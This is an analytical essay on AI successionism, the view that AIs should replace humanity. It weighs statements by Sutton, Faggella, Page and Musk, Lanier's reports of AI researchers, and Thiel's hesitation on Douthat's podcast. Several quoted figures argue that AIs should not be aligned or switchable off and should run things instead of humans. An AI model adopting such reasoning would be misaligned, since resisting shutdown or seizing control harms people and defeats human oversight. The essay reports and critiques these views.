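# Reports and admissions of AI successionism among Silicon Valley technologists

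## What AI successionism is and who has endorsed it openly

AI successionism is the view that artificial minds are humanity's rightful heirs and that people should let them replace humanity, even if humans die out. The label is recent, but the roboticist Hans Moravec was writing warmly about machine "descendants" in 1987. The paper *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such ideas as gradually gaining momentum in recent years. Over the same period, several companies have set out to build superintelligence, meaning software far better than any human at every kind of thinking.

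Critics who believe AI successionism has a real following in Silicon Valley often cite the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's reports of what AI researchers tell him in private. They also cite the investor Peter Thiel's hesitation in June 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Neither is a declaration by someone who holds the view, but other people have made such declarations, and readers need them for comparison when weighing these two episodes.

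### The view and its neighbours

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026) quotes a fuller definition by Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox. According to Samuel, successionists see AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution". They think AIs may become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values (to train them to want what people want). Successionists believe we should hand over the world to AIs, "even if that means we go extinct".

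Under that last clause, a successionist would accept human extinction but need not aim for it or want anybody killed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction while staying open to the replacement of humanity as we know it, and it cites the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella here. A successionist does have to claim that the succession should happen, and much confusion comes from people hearing that claim where the speaker never made it.

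Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the circles that produced these ideas and now writes against them, separates the descriptive claim that the future will be digital from the normative claim that it ought to be in *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, an April 2025 essay in Truthdig. Torres estimates that just about everyone in Silicon Valley accepts the descriptive claim, because nearly everyone there assumes that nobody can stop technical progress. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, made such a prediction in a 2024 interview, saying that the biological share of all intelligence would eventually fall below one percent. Torres thinks many in the Valley also accept the normative claim, but a person can expect a digital future and dread it, so showing that someone endorses it takes separate evidence for each person.

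Some people accept rule by AI without wanting it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he believed that nobody could now prevent its arrival. He thought AI rule was still much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die. A successionist, by contrast, would prefer rule by a good AI to every other outcome.

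Of the views related to AI successionism, transhumanism is the hardest to distinguish from it. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death, and some hope to live on through mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Torres contrasts this with the successionist plan to build autonomous AIs from scratch, which would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres does not count Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an AI successionist, though Altman signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain preserved for later digitisation.

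Torres counts many such people as "pro-extinctionists", Torres's own term for anyone who thinks our biological species should give way to posthumans, whether AIs or altered humans. Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it leaves these people out. Some transhumanists want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary people, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds it implausible, arguing that ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use resources that the posthumans could spend on something else. This argument is about what would follow from the coexistence view, and it doesn't show that the people who hold the view secretly want that outcome.

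### Open endorsements

The earliest modern example is a 1987 text by Moravec, though it is a mixed case. He expected machines to grow from simple devices into entities as complex as ourselves, and then into something beyond everything we know, in whom we could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Webb Wright, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, 2026). By speaking of pride, he approves of this future as well as predicting it. But Wright also describes Moravec as expecting human minds to move into "immortal code", so some of the descendants might be us, and a strict reader could classify him as a transhumanist.

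Richard Sutton's endorsement is less ambiguous. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, has argued that "succession to AI is inevitable". In the same argument, as Truthdig quotes it, he grants that AI "could displace us from existence" and concludes that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it". His conclusion doesn't follow from his prediction, because many inevitable things are worth resisting for as long as resistance delays them.

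David A. Price later questioned Sutton for a Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length. Sutton compared AIs to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Price then asked whether Sutton could accept it if AIs chose to exterminate humans. Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He said that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

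When asked about extermination, Sutton said on the record that he would accept it if humans were holding the universe back. He did not claim that they are, and he did not say who would judge this or by what standard.

Price also sets out the reasoning behind successionism. Its supporters hold that silicon and biology are only different materials for a mind to run on and that a conscious mind is worth the same on either, so favouring humans as such is a prejudice. They conclude that if AIs could have richer minds than ours, the universe would go better with AIs in charge. The claim that a mind's material doesn't affect its worth is respectable philosophy. The conclusion needs two further premises, that the AIs will be conscious and that a gain in value elsewhere can justify pushing aside beings who already exist. Most people who grant the initial claim would balk at the second premise.

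*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) names Sutton and another well-known AI scientist, Jürgen Schmidhuber, in a passage on technology leaders who regard AIs as humanity's "rightful heir". It argues that many such thinkers seem to be "conflating evolution with progress and goodness". It adds that even a convinced successionist has no reason to hurry, because slowing AI development would at worst deprive their intergalactic utopia of a few colonised galaxies per year.

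Faggella has gone furthest in turning the idea into a programme. He runs an AI market research firm, Emerj, and hosts a podcast called "The Trajectory". He uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, control the government and determine the future of life. He says creating one should be the great moral aim of advanced AI. In June 2025 Wired reported on a symposium he held on the subject in a San Francisco mansion, and the Center for Genetics and Society republished part of the report. Faggella told the reporter that the event focused on "posthuman transition" and "not on AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental task a person can.

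His definition excludes an AI that is merely powerful, so a person could accept the definition and still oppose every system that anyone is likely to build soon. But he states the principle without reservation, writing on Facebook that "whatever carries the most sentience SHOULD be the one running the show".

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, would be the most powerful person on the list, but the evidence for his views is someone else's account. Page and Musk argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2015, and the MIT professor Max Tegmark described the argument two years later in his book "Life 3.0", as Frank Landymore recounts in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. (Slashdot's extract dates the conversation to 2017, probably confusing it with the book's publication date.) According to Tegmark, Page argued passionately that digital life is "the natural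 and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and thought a good outcome almost certain if people left digital minds free and did not try to stop or enslave them.

"Desirable" is a normative word and seems to put Page close to Sutton, but the sentence is Tegmark's summary of a conversation at a party, and it doesn't show which words Page used. It also leaves out whether Page expected humans to disappear. Someone confident that free digital minds will turn out well may be picturing a future with people in it.

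### Musk's bootloader posts

Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader since 2014, and three of his posts show how his wording has changed. Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026) that a bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer starts. It loads the operating system and then goes inactive, though the computer doesn't necessarily delete it.

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that such a role was unfortunately "increasingly probable". In an interview with Axios, he called AI an "existential threat" and said that humans must merge with machines to overcome it. This is a transhumanist position, far from the view that humans should step aside for AI.

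In the second post, on 2 April 2025, Musk recalled his earlier remark and said that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He left out the hope and the "unfortunately" of the earlier remark. Davis thinks the post shows Musk giving up after a decade of trying to fit superintelligence into a human future, and she also hears something like awe in it. Taken literally, the post is only a prediction, and both of her readings depend on what Musk left out.

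"Propagating super intelligence to the stars", Elon Musk wrote on 5 October 2026, is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The context was fairly light. President Trump had signed an order in late September renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and Mike Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, describes Musk adopting the new term on X and agreeing to rename one of his companies to match. Musk wrote the bootloader post in the same vein, replying to a user who had pointed out that he was "calling it SI in 2014". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning while continuing to highlight the risks of AI.

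Musk's post alarmed many readers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines", and credited Torres with having long warned of it. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that we are building a "successor species". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects these reactions and reports that "many" read the post as being about replacing humans.

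Torres reads Musk's post somewhat differently from Marcus, who takes it to be about machines replacing people. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) sets the post beside an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses radical changes to human biology and the uploading of minds. It presents both as signs of what Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL, a family of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they say shapes Silicon Valley. In Torres's view, the post belongs to a broader hope for a posthuman future in which some of the posthumans would be former humans.

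Torres's category seems to fit Musk better, since Musk has said that people must merge with machines. But both critics add to what Musk wrote. Marcus adds the word "replace", and Torres has Musk claiming that humanity is "nothing more than" a bootloader. Musk approved of superintelligence, started by humanity, spreading to the stars. He didn't say what should happen to humanity afterwards.

He said more about that two weeks later, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) is a Chinese-language digest of the interview, so the exact wording is uncertain. According to the digest, Musk said the threat to human survival remained and that no individual could halt the race. He did not expect humans to keep control of a superintelligence, which would treat them much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. His remedy was to build AI curious enough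 to find human civilisation worth keeping. That sounds like a prediction combined with a very modest hope that people survive, which makes the strongest reading of the October post hard to sustain.

### Four grades of evidence

These cases fall into four grades, from firmest to weakest, according to how much a reader has to take on trust before concluding that a particular person holds the view. The order doesn't indicate how common the view is, because even excellent evidence about one person, such as Sutton's statement, is very little evidence about anyone else.

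1. **A person's own statement.** Sutton said under his own name that we should embrace succession. Only the meaning is left to argue about, although Musk's posts show how much arguing that can take.
2. **A named witness quoting a named speaker.** Tegmark's account of Page is the example. The witness may have misheard or tidied up, but Page can correct him, and so can anyone else who was listening.
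3. **A named witness quoting unnamed speakers.** Lanier's reports of private talk among AI researchers belong here, as does Teslo's resigned lab employee. No outsider can go back to the speakers and ask whether they were serious.
4. **An inference from someone's reaction.** When Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel's reply began with an "Uh", as Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, relates. He had not stated the successionist view, and a listener who finds it in the pause has to supply it.

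## Jaron Lanier's reports of what AI researchers say in private

Jaron Lanier is a technologist whose job puts him close to AI researchers but doesn't require him to flatter them. According to UnHerd's introduction to a May 2023 interview with him, he entered New Mexico State University at 13, joined the games company Atari at 23 and went on to develop the first virtual reality headsets and gloves. He has worked at Microsoft since 2006. In a podcast interview that Pangambam S (2026) transcribed in *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*, Lanier said that Microsoft even encourages him to criticise it, as long as he makes clear that he doesn't speak for the company.

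Lanier also likes the technologists he disagrees with, so a grudge is unlikely to explain what he says about them. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) compared them to religious believers whom he respects without sharing their beliefs, and called the people who had done well in the new digital economy "cool".

### A humanist who says there is no AI

"My attitude is that there is no AI," Lanier (2023) wrote in an essay for Tablet magazine. He meant that a program like ChatGPT mashes up things that people have written and drawn, and that calling the result a new being hides those people. He would rather call it a form of collaboration. In *Will AI become God?* (2025), an interview on Vox's podcast The Gray Area, he added that technology makes sense only if it has "a designated beneficiary", and he objected to treating the technology itself as that beneficiary. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier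 says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports an April lecture in which he still complained that "normally we talk about AI as a thing".

Lanier told UnHerd that nobody can be certain whether another being, human or machine, has inner experience, so believing in it is always a matter of faith. He thinks more people will come to harm if people stop believing in one another's inner lives, so anyone who wants people to survive has a practical reason to put that faith in people rather than machines. He likened this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one might as well believe in God in case heaven and hell are real, though he doesn't accept Pascal's own version. He also thinks that "demoting" the computer makes it easier to explain and control.

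Lanier states a premise of his argument openly: "If you care about people at all, if you want people to survive". A successionist wants people to survive only until something better can take over, so the argument gives a successionist no reason to change course. Lanier can't persuade people who reject the premise, and he would naturally notice and remember them. He has also called belief in superintelligence a kind of religion since 2014, which may lead him to mistake speculation for religious conviction.

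Lanier's best-known story also fits a theory he already held. He told UnHerd that as a boy he used to call AI "womb envy", and that the desire to create life in a computer tends to belong to men who haven't had children yet. Two years later he was telling people about young AI scientists who refused to have children for the sake of AI. The story could fit his theory without his having invented or embellished anything, but he was primed to pick out such a remark from a long lunch.

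### His reports from 2014 to 2025

In the 2014 essay, published on the website Edge, Lanier described a "domineering subculture" that was the wealthiest and most influential in the technical world. Its members had long held that people were inevitably making computers that would be smarter and better than us and would "take over from us". That is mainly a descriptive claim, and Lanier said that some people liked the prospect and others didn't. As an example of those who liked it, he had an unnamed "figure" declare that "people had their chance and now we should give it to the machines". This statement is successionist, but Lanier offered it as the sort of thing people say in the public argument about AI, and didn't say who had said it or where.

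His main complaint then was about who profits from the belief in intelligent machines, and he worried much less about anyone wanting humanity gone. Translation programs depended on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who weren't paid for them, and talk of an intelligent machine made those people easy to overlook. He compared this to telling labourers that their pyramids serve a god when they serve an elite.

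By January 2023, in the Tablet essay, Lanier was describing hopes as well as predictions. He wrote that technologists expected to transcend ordinary life, and that for some this meant "moving from a world of people to a world of superintelligent AI entities". He said he wasn't exaggerating and called these "typical aspirations" in tech culture. But in his next sentence he wrote that "we'll be uploaded and become parts of AIs". The people with these hopes planned to join the AIs themselves, which makes them transhumanists on most readings.

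In other interviews that year, Lanier spoke of extinction as a danger he himself feared. He told UnHerd that we could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". In a March 2023 interview with the Guardian, which Landymore quotes, he said that AI could spread fake news faster and more cheaply, and that this was "where we might see our extinction". The claim that AI researchers would welcome extinction dates from 2025.

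That year he reported such talk on three occasions. The earliest was an essay in the New Yorker, "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", which Lanier's own list of his writings dates to 22 March. There he mentioned in passing a "crazy" idea that was going round AI conferences, namely that parenthood makes people too attached to the human species. (The summary comes from David A. Price's later Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot excerpts.)

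Vox published the Gray Area interview on 7 April, edited for length and clarity. The interviewer asked Lanier whether the anxiety about human extinction, some of it from serious people in AI, felt to him like religious hysteria. Lanier said he talks all the time to "the people who believe that stuff", and that "increasingly, a lot of them" thought it would be good to "wipe out people". He said they thought the AI future would be better and saw humanity as a "disposable temporary container for the birth of AI". He added, "I hear that opinion quite a lot." Truthdig reproduces the passage.

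As an example, Lanier said that "just the other day", at a lunch in Palo Alto, some young AI scientists had said they would never have a "bio baby". They said that a parent catches the "mind virus" of the biological world and becomes committed to the human child, when it is much more important to be committed to the AI of the future. They concluded that having human babies is "fundamentally unethical". Mark O'Connell quoted the story within three weeks in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025).

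By Lanier's account, the scientists were making a strong normative claim, that people should not have children. If everyone followed their advice, humanity would die out within about a century, but the claim falls short of wanting to wipe people out because nobody would be killed.

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published Price's essay on the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", his name for people in AI who aren't troubled by the thought of AIs displacing humanity. Lanier told Price that AI researchers regularly expressed such sentiments at dinners, parties and wherever else they got together. He mentioned the "mind virus" again, this time as something that biases people towards their own kind "when clearly what we should do is get out of the way".

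### "A lot of them" and a "small" number

Lanier also told Price that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", although they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Six months earlier he had said that "a lot of them" wanted to wipe out people.

Lanier's two statements can both be true because he was counting different things. In the Vox interview, "them" refers to the people who believe "that stuff", which seems, from the interviewer's question, to mean those who take AI-driven extinction seriously. They are only part of the AI world, so a large share of them can still be a small number of people. Hearing an opinion "quite a lot" also depends on how often its holders voice it. A dozen believers who talk about it at every conference could account for much of what Lanier heard.

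This charitable reading doesn't fully resolve the difficulty. If the sentiments really are staples of conversation wherever AI researchers meet, then either more than a small number of people hold them or many people like discussing an idea they don't hold. The second seems quite likely for a group that enjoys thought experiments, but Lanier doesn't say which he meant.

Lanier's October remark is the better guide to how common the view is. Price had gone to him wondering how common the idea was "among AI people", and "small" was part of his answer. In April, Lanier was answering a question about religious hysteria, and he used "a lot of them" loosely while leading into a story. The lower estimate also made his account less alarming, and someone determined to alarm readers would probably have avoided it.

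The claim about "stations of great influence" is harder to assess because Lanier doesn't say who these people are or whether they run companies, lead research teams or are merely famous. Richard Sutton, who has said publicly that we should embrace succession to AI, is among the most respected scientists in the field, but Landymore points out that he isn't making the decisions at a big technology company or designing its models. Without knowing which kind of influence Lanier meant, readers can't tell whether successionists could act on their views.

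### What could be wrong with the reports

Lanier names nobody, and the scientists from Palo Alto may not have meant it. "Bio baby" sounds like a joke, or slang from people who enjoy sounding outrageous. They were also having lunch with a man famous for saying that AI doesn't exist, and some young researchers would be tempted to tease him. Lanier was at the table and seems to have believed they were serious, but he doesn't describe their tone or say whether he pressed them.

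His wording is also a problem. The lunch is the only scene he describes in any detail, and nobody in it proposes wiping out people. That phrase is his own summary of many conversations, and by October he was using the considerably milder "get out of the way". He could have used either phrase for someone who told him that it would be fine for AIs to replace us in the long run.

The people Lanier talks to aren't a representative sample of AI researchers. He meets them at conferences and lunches in and around Silicon Valley, where people with strong views about the future of intelligence are presumably overrepresented, and he has no reason to report the ones who talked about other things.

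Lanier's consistency over the years makes his reports somewhat more credible. He was describing a subculture with quasi-religious hopes for AI long before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. But the content of his reports changed a lot, from a takeover that some people liked, to uploading, to wiping out people. The subculture's views may well have changed, since Lanier himself said "increasingly", or he may have begun describing them more sharply. The three reports from 2025 also share an unusual idea, that having children biases people towards humanity, so they could all come from a handful of conversations within one circle of friends. However, he places the idea at conferences as well as at the lunch, which suggests that he heard it more than once.

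I would not ask these reports to carry a number.

There is good reason to believe that Lanier heard AI researchers rank future AIs above human beings, and other people have heard the same thing.

### What other listeners heard

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports that a researcher at one of the major AI companies told her it was okay if humans didn't survive at all. They were talking on a hotel balcony in Manhattan after a "Worthy Successor" symposium that Daniel Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, three months after Wired reported on his similar event in a San Francisco mansion. Samuel describes the researcher as more radical than the others at the table. He said AIs had learned from human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level," he told her cheerfully, "I'm okay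 with it."

Samuel's account is better evidence than the Palo Alto lunch in one respect, because it includes the man's reasoning and mood as well as his conclusion. He is still anonymous, because Faggella's organisers invited Samuel on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers.

The others on the balcony didn't all agree with him. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with us and then to control its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group of people to make it through. A listener who later reported that "a lot of them" wanted to replace humanity would have been roughly right but would have left out most of these differences. The same may have happened with some of Lanier's conversations.

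Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. She notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. But those who attended didn't necessarily agree with successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke up for AI as a tool that serves people. Faggella told him that he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella was more or less joking, but the joke works only if successionists are rare elsewhere.

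She also points to effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible and has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. This suggests that powerful people like the movement, but it is weak evidence that they accept human extinction, because a person could easily join for the faster technology without thinking about Verdon's remark on biology.

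Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, has heard remarks much like those Lanier reports. In a podcast recorded in June 2026, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi about a man at a conference workshop who was tired of everyone worrying about what would happen to humans. He was more worried about the question "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By "monkeys" he meant humans. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving than humans, and he didn't want humans to stay in charge of governments and companies. Another influential person told her on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

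The man at the workshop clearly wanted AIs in charge, while the one on the walk had only lost interest in people. According to Sun, neither said that humans should die. Both attitudes worry her because they make it hard to agree even that humans should stay in control of their governments.

Ruxandra Teslo's account from November 2026 shows how easily a listener could overcount successionists. The lab employee she describes expected AI to rule permanently but did not want it to, and sounded resigned. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She had also heard some people say that the disappearance of all humans would be acceptable if something better replaced us. Only this smaller group are successionists, but someone who heard both views at the same party might well count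 everyone as one.

### How common the view is

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would want AI to replace humanity, so the only estimates are impressions. Most people who have reported such talk think few hold the view. Lanier called the number small. Price called it "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Sun said she didn't think it was "the majority belief or common belief within the AI labs". Teslo wrote that successionism doesn't seem "popular or common" and that most people want humanity to survive. Their agreement is some evidence, since all four were trying to draw attention to the view and had little reason to play it down. Samuel is the exception. She called it "not a fringe view", though much of her case concerns the influence of successionists.

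Nina Panickssery, who rejects successionism, gives a higher estimate. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she says that "a large fraction" of people in AI safety and alignment would approve of an AI taking humanity's place if it were advanced enough and well enough aligned. This is her impression, and she offers no figures. She is also describing a different group from Lanier's and a much more attractive scenario, because the AI she has in mind would already have good values. Many people might accept that replacement in a thought experiment and still be horrified by a plan to replace humanity with any AI that a company is likely to build. A survey would need separate questions about the two scenarios, and would need to distinguish people who want the replacement from people who merely expect it.

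## Peter Thiel's hesitation over whether the human race should endure

Peter Thiel was recorded speaking under his own name, so readers don't have to rely on a witness, as they do for the researchers Lanier described. However, Thiel said very little.

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook, and helped finance the political careers of Donald Trump and J.D. Vance. He is also a Christian who takes biblical prophecy seriously. On 26 June 2025 the New York Times published a long interview with him on Douthat's podcast, "Interesting Times". They talked about economic stagnation, Trump, Mars, AI and the Antichrist. The part about the future of the human race began about 35 minutes in, according to the chapter times in the notes to the episode, *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*.

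### The exchange

*The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) quotes the exchange at length. Douthat began by saying that a number of people deeply involved in AI see it as a way to transcend "our mortal flesh", either by creating "a successor species" or through "some kind of merger of mind and machine". He then asked Thiel whether this was fantasy, hype, delusion or a way to raise money, and whether Thiel worried about it.

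Thiel said, "Um, yeah." If he was answering the last question, he meant that he did worry about it, but he may only have been filling a pause while he thought.

Douthat said to Thiel, "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" Thiel said "Uh", and Douthat told him that he was hesitating. Thiel replied, "Well, I don't know. I would—I would", and Douthat exclaimed that this was a long hesitation. "There's so many questions implicit in this," Thiel said. Douthat then asked, "Should the human race survive?" Thiel said "Yes" and, after Douthat said "OK", added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems."

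According to an editorial in the magazine Comment, the exchange lasted twenty seconds. Douthat spoke four times, so no single silence can have lasted very long, and Thiel may have broken off some sentences because Douthat was talking. The editorial also marks a pause just before Thiel's "Yes", but Heer's and Torres's versions don't. A pause there would be more troubling than the earlier ones, because by then Douthat was asking only whether the human race should survive.

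His two questions differed slightly. The first came straight after talk of successor species and mergers, so "endure" could mean lasting in something like our present form. The second asked only whether humanity should survive. Someone who hopes technology will change people enormously could say yes to the second question and still not know how to answer the first.

### Changing heart, mind and body

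Thiel didn't say which problems he wanted to solve radically. The blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) reproduces a passage from a little earlier in which he wondered whether dementia and mortality were simply unsolvable. After the exchange, according to Heer, he spoke of his hopes of overcoming death. So "these problems" probably meant disease and death. If so, the "but" introduced a further wish for human beings rather than a condition on their survival.

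He then turned to transhumanism. He mentioned cross-dressing and sex-change surgery, and Torres quotes him as saying that "we want more transformation than that". "We want you to be able to change your heart," he said, as well as your mind and whole body.

Thiel connected this with Christianity, presenting technology as a way to reach the eternal life it has long promised. He had explained the connection more fully to Mary Harrington in UnHerd's *Peter Thiel on the dangers of progress* (2022). She asked whether people could keep their humanity when technology was so transformative. Thiel replied that the idea of an eternal, unchanging nature came from the classical world, not Christianity, and that the word "nature" never occurs in the Old Testament. He thought Christians should criticise transhumanism for being "not radical enough", because it tries to transform bodies but not souls. This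 may be why he put heart and mind before the body in his 2025 list.

The American Conservative's *Between Grace and Nature*, a sympathetic commentary on the Harrington interview, objects that Thiel has left out the Christian idea of creation, in which created things can change greatly while becoming more fully what they are, as an acorn does in growing into an oak. If human beings have a nature to fulfil, some changes would fulfil it and others would destroy it. Thiel's argument includes no such test, so he would find it harder to say when altered people had stopped being the human race.

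When the conversation turned to mind uploading, Thiel rejected the idea for himself, saying "I'd rather have my body" and "I don't want just a computer program that simulates me".

### What the hesitation could mean

The most alarming interpretation is that Thiel has some sympathy with AI replacing humanity and was reluctant to admit it. The evidence for this is that he hesitated right after Douthat had mentioned a successor species, when anyone who found the idea repellent could easily have said so. He didn't, and he didn't criticise the people Douthat had described. But when Douthat asked whether humanity should survive, he said that it should. His next sentence was about what he would like "us" to do, and he addressed the one about hearts and minds to "you", so both were about people who would still be around to be changed.

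Thiel's preference for his own body also counts against this interpretation. Successionists regard a preference for biological minds as a prejudice, but he spoke of "just" a program, as if the digital version would lack something important. Uploading is also the mildest form of a digital future, because it at least promises to preserve particular people. Someone who rejects even that would be unlikely to support handing the world to programs that were never people.

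Thiel's remark makes it less likely that he sympathizes with replacement, but doesn't rule it out. He may doubt only that an upload would be *him*, and someone who thinks uploading is a kind of death can still believe that AIs will have rich minds of their own. He was also talking about what he wanted for himself, which may not be what he wants for everyone. Even Torres, a severe critic, writes that Thiel does not endorse replacement by autonomous AIs, as far as Torres can tell.

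A better explanation of what Thiel said next is that he was unsure whether radically transformed people would still count as "the human race". Douthat's lead-in had mentioned a merger of mind and machine, so the doubt would have been natural. It would also explain why Thiel answered the question about survival and then immediately began talking about transformation. The episode notes give this stretch the title "How will the human race evolve? Should it?", which suggests that the programme's makers heard a discussion of change at least as much as one of extinction. Thiel never voiced the doubt, though. He said there were many questions but didn't name any, so listeners have to infer them from his later remarks.

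Even if Thiel meant this, he wasn't promising that people would stay as they are. He said he wanted people "to be able to" change, which sounds like an option rather than a requirement, but he didn't say what would happen to those who declined.

Thiel may also have hesitated because he habitually picks a question apart before answering it. Earlier in the interview, Douthat asked what he thought he was investing in when he invested in AI, and Thiel began, "Well, I don't know. There's a lot of layers to this." He also began his answer about the human race with "Well, I don't know", words that nobody would take as a confession in the answer about AI. When Douthat said that Elon Musk might still believe in Mars, Thiel asked what Mars meant. Six months later, while discussing a Gen Z revolution with three young journalists for The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025),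 he said that "maybe this is not the right way to frame the questions".

Thiel often picks a question apart before answering it, but not always. When Douthat asked whether his old diagnosis of stagnation still held, Thiel said "Yes" and then qualified it. He could have answered the question about whether the human race should endure in the same way. The difference may be only that he had defended the stagnation thesis for many years and had an answer ready. Still, most people would have said yes to Douthat before thinking about definitions, and Thiel's habit explains how he hesitated better than it explains why this question seemed to him to need so much analysis.

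Thiel probably hesitated because of that habit and because he was unsure what "the human race" covers. Sympathy for replacing humans with AI is consistent with his pause, but with very little of what he said next.

### Stagnation and AI

Thiel's other statements about AI mostly concern economic growth. He believes that technical progress accelerated from 1750 to 1970 and then slowed in nearly every field except computing. In "Against Edenism", a 2015 essay that The American Conservative quotes, he argued that without technological progress "we end up with a zero-sum world", where one person can gain only if another loses. He doubted that representative democracy could survive in such a world, since it depends on compromises that leave both sides better off.

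Thiel sees AI as a partial remedy for stagnation. He told Douthat that it was "more than a nothing burger" and less than a total transformation of society. He guessed that it was about as big as the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps one percent a year to economic growth for 10 to 15 years. He wasn't sure this would be enough to end the stagnation, and said he would also like trips to Mars and cures for dementia. "If all we have is A.I., I will take it," he said. He also suspected that an AI that was only "conventionally smart", or conformist, might lack the kind of intelligence that matters.

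In the interview, Thiel valued AI for what it might do for a stagnant human society, and was lukewarm even about that, whereas a successionist values AIs for what they are or may become. He did not expect the AI he was describing to replace humanity. His estimate of its power was very modest by the standards of late 2026, and he may have raised it since, but it is a good guide to his thinking at the time.

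He sounded much the same in December 2025. The Spectator took its headline from his remark that he had long been "allergic to AI", but he was objecting to the term, which he called a horrible buzzword. He also complained that a few big companies might capture most of the returns from the technology, and that it was probably more of a substitute for human labour than a complement to it. But if society had no other source of growth, he said, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

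### The Antichrist and the end of the world

Thiel uses the idea of the Antichrist to attack people who want to slow AI down. In Christian prophecy, the Antichrist is a false saviour who wins power over the world before the end of history. Thiel set out his version in an interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, recorded in October 2024. He began with two old novels about the Antichrist that never explain how one man could take over the world. Thiel's explanation was that people have known since 1945 that technology could destroy them, so a leader who talked constantly about Armageddon, the final catastrophe, could frighten them into accepting a world government in exchange for safety.

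Thiel thinks AI could provide such a pretext. He argued that a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Thiel said that Armageddon and the Antichrist were both bad options and that people should look for a third way. In one example he gave, a world state comes to power but "somehow the AI still goes mad and you still get to Armageddon". He wants to avoid disasters such as an AI destroying humanity, but he thinks people should worry far more about world government because so few of them do. He also said that giving up dangerous technologies is, in some sense, even more dangerous, since a society without growth would turn nasty and then totalitarian.

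He has since applied the argument to particular people. In a closed-door lecture in San Francisco in September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to recordings that Gizmodo quotes. Yudkowsky is a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, Thiel was an early funder of MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded.

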